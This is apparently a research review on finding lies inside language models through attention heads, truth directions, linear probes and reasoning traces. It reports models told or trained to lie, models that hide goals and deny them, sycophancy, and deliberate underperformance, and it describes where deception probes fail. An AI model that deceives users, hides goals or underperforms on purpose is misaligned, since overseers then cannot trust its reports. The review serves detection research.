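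Early work on instructed lying found that particular heads matter. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Meta's LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true. Its accuracy could exceed 95% with honest prompts and often fell below 5% with the best lying prompts. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have used the truth to get the answers wrong.

Campbell and colleagues then ran a lying prompt but replaced some heads' outputs with those the same heads had produced under an honest prompt. Doing this for every head in layers 19 to 23 brought accuracy on scientific facts to 64%. Doing it for only 46 of those heads, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, brought it to 83%. They suspect that some of the other heads inhibit the right answer, which would mean that heads have opposing effects on the output. Another possible explanation is that replacing too many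 outputs adds noise. Replacing the outputs of the same 46 heads worked less well on some other subjects, such as inventions, where accuracy reached only 40%, compared with 81% under the honest prompt.

Two later studies of Llama-3.1-8B linked lying to a similarly small number of heads. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) switched off each of the 64 heads in layers 13 and 15 in turn and found that only a few affected the model's ability to lie. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) put heads' average outputs from lying prompts into honest runs. Most heads had little effect individually, but a handful in the middle layers together produced most of the change in behaviour. The same number of randomly chosen heads produced almost none.

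Yang and colleagues also measured how the model's representation of truth changes during a lie. In each layer, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction that separates true from false. They did this separately for honest and lying prompts. The two directions were nearly the same in early layers, began to diverge around layer 9 of 32, and were nearly opposite by the later layers. Campbell and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in the older model, where classifiers trained to recognise true statements under honest prompts were as little as 10% accurate under lying prompts after about layer 23.

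This reversal is a problem for the argument that disagreement among heads could expose deception. If a few heads in the middle layers turn "true" into "false", later heads read the altered version and may all support the lie. The conflict would then be between layers, not between heads in the same layer. By the time the model writes its answer, its heads may agree on a lie as much as they would on a true statement.

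The reversal also occurred without dishonesty, when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or the right from another person's viewpoint. It seems to happen when a model works out one answer and has to convert it into another, as it does when lying.

Hallucinations showed no such clear reversal, which could help distinguish them from lies. However, Yang and colleagues counted a question as hallucinated only if the model got it wrong in at least eight of ten attempts. On true-or-false questions, this threshold mostly selects errors the model repeats, so the comparison is more informative about learned mistakes than about confabulation.

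### Heads that resist agreement

Sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim, provides better evidence that heads push against a false answer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) measured how much each head's output vector changes when a claim is false instead of true. Across twelve open models, between 40% and 87% of the most responsive heads were the same whether the model was judging a statement or was given a user's opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off these shared heads raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements changed only from 69% to 70%.

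These heads must normally make the model less likely to agree, which is the kind of opposition the hopeful argument needs. But a detector has to recognise the 28% of cases in which the model agrees anyway. The experiment alone doesn't show that the heads still opposed agreement in those cases, because it compares false claims with true ones regardless of how the model responded. The ranking also uses only the size of the change in each head's output, so it can rank two heads highly without showing that they push in opposite directions.

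Pandey also ranked heads for instructed lying in seven models. Depending on the model, between 25% and 74% of the top heads were also top heads for sycophancy, so the two behaviors share part of their mechanism.

### Detecting lies with probes

Researchers have put more effort into probes that detect lies from the residual stream. These probes test whether lying leaves any usable trace, though they don't compare heads.

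*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes the best-known design, a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations as it processed the same facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The paper reported that the classifier caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found that the published code set the warning threshold on individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this reduced detection on a set of role-played lies to 73.2%.

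Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high if lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 answers, this detector would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and also flag 999 honest answers, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right.

There may also be no single trace of deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The best probes were over 90% accurate, but those trained on the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. By repeatedly removing the direction a probe had used and looking for another, the researchers found between 20 and nearly 100 directions per model that separated the two kinds of argument. Some of these may reflect differences in style or content that merely accompany deception.

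A model told to lie may also differ from one that lies because of its training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One kind, for example, treats the user as a woman, using feminine grammar when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. They tested three detectors: the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues; their own probe, which reads the model's reply to "did you lie?"; and a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

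| | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes still rank lies above honest answers fairly often, but a threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer separates the two kinds of answer. Another language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

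A larger probe with more training data recovers much of the loss. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 conversations, half of which end in a statement that the model should be able to identify as false. They tested their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens, on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, about 0.8 for the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

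In one case, a model recommends a fictional cloud company to business customers and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt said that the customer was using the free version, where the model behaves normally, the probe caught only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal of promoting the company when it serves free customers. If so, the probe had no lie to detect, although the model still had the hidden behaviour.

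The probe's advantage over the output is less clear. As a baseline, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this baseline and 0.908 for the probe. Even when the model wrote a denial, its output probabilities contained much of the information about its truthfulness. A measure of disagreement among heads would be worth computing only if it outperformed this baseline.

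Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on falsehoods that nobody had staged for an experiment, such as Chinese models' false answers about politically sensitive events. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But the test included only answers that the grader rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, so it provides little evidence about subtler evasions.

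### Written reasoning and the answer inside

A mismatch may also appear in written reasoning, because the text may not show when the model settled on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer after each step of reasoning. They counted the model as committed if this exceeded 30%, then checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the model's commitment and the text matched on only 61.9% of steps.

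In 58% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues' detectors flagged, the model kept writing out reasoning after it had apparently settled on an answer, and the answer's probability hardly changed. They call these "confabulated steps", but the term refers only to the timing, not to arbitrary wrong answers. Replacing the text of steps that fitted only this category left accuracy almost unchanged.

A mismatch between a model's text and its internal answer is a poor sign of deception or even of error. One 32-billion-parameter model solved 98.3% of a set of planning problems, yet the two matched on only 32.9% of steps. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so if a model had reached a different answer internally, the logit lens reading would stay low and the step could count as a match.

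### When a falsehood is not a lie

A model can also state something false while playing a character or quoting someone. It still has the truth available in those cases, so a detector that responds to a conflict between the truth and the text could mistake role-play or quotation for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes evidence that earlier deception probes often flag fiction and role-play.

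von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what such probes respond to. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first each answer kept its own prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character. In a second test, they put both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.

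A third test checked whether the probes could distinguish truthfulness from instruction-following. The prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, as more truthful than "[11]", a wrong answer in the requested format. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
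|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All four earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the last test, so they tended to rank the wrong answer that followed the instructions as more truthful. The new probe scored perfectly on that test because its training data included questions with instructions to answer falsely. Its performance on the characters is more impressive because they were not in its training data.

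Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's false claims as lies even when it is playing a flat-earther, because false information can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for giving it. Their new probe therefore succeeds by treating role-play and lying alike, which makes it suitable for catching falsehoods but not for determining whether a model is trying to deceive.

Instructed lies have a related weakness, because a model that lies on command is doing what it was told, while one that lies to hide a goal is working against the person it is talking to. Yang and colleagues tested how well a classifier transfers from one kind of lie to another. When the model had explicit instructions, the classifier distinguished lies from honest answers and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 68% on prompts that only gave the model a motive, such as a salesperson's commission.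 That is well above the 33% expected by chance, but even these prompts supplied the motive. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no examples of a highly capable model that lies strategically about its goals, which may be the case that matters most.

### An experiment with matched answers

None of these studies measures whether heads disagree with each other more when a model lies. They show that a few heads can turn a lie on or off, and that a lie often leaves a trace in the residual stream. But that trace can exist without heads disagreeing. A direct test would compare head disagreement across several kinds of answer from the same model.

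| Kind of answer | How to identify it | Disagreement if the hopeful argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Right every time, however the question is worded | Normal |
| Honest error | The same wrong answer every time | Normal |
| Confabulation | Wrong answers that change between attempts or wordings | High |
| Lie | Right under a neutral prompt, false when there is a reason to lie | High |
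| Role-play or quotation | The same false statement, openly presented as someone else's | Lower than for a lie |

Researchers could establish what the model knows as Hollinsworth and colleagues did in one test, by keeping a question only if the model chose the same answer ten times out of ten. The lies should include some the model is instructed to tell, some for which the prompt supplies only a motive, and denials from models trained to hide something. Each lie needs an honest counterpart under similar pressure, because otherwise the heads might be responding to the pressure instead of the lie. For example, a salesperson who profits from a false claim about one product could profit from a true claim about another.

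The answers also have to match in topic, length and confidence, so that none of these can explain a difference between them. Confidence will be hardest to match for confabulations, because those that change with the random seed are uncertain by definition. The useful confabulations are those that change only when the prompt is reworded, since the model can be confident in each version.

For each answer, researchers would measure all three kinds of disagreement (attention, votes and masking) and compare each measurement with the same heads' behaviour on correct answers. To measure which answers the heads favour, they should compare the model's answer with the true one and, separately, with the model's second choice. Only the second comparison would be possible in practice, when the true answer is unknown.

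If a model answers the same prompt truthfully on one attempt and lies on another, its internal values are identical until the first word that differs. Measurements taken before that word will be the same for both attempts, so researchers would need to compare different prompts to study the decision to lie, and measure at later words to study its effects.

The comparison with role-play tests whether the signal is specific to deception. If heads disagree just as much when a model quotes a falsehood, they are responding to the conflict between the statement and the truth. If disagreement is high for both confabulations and lies, it could serve as a general warning but couldn't distinguish between them. It would also have to outperform token entropy, a good residual-stream probe and asking the model "did you respond truthfully?", on topics and kinds of lie that were not used to choose the heads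 or the threshold.

As a last step, researchers could test whether the conflict is real by switching off the heads that seem to favour the truth while the model is lying. If the lie becomes more probable, those heads were making it less likely. If its probability stays the same, either the heads had little effect or self-repair hid their effect. Replacing their outputs with those from an honest run would help to tell which.
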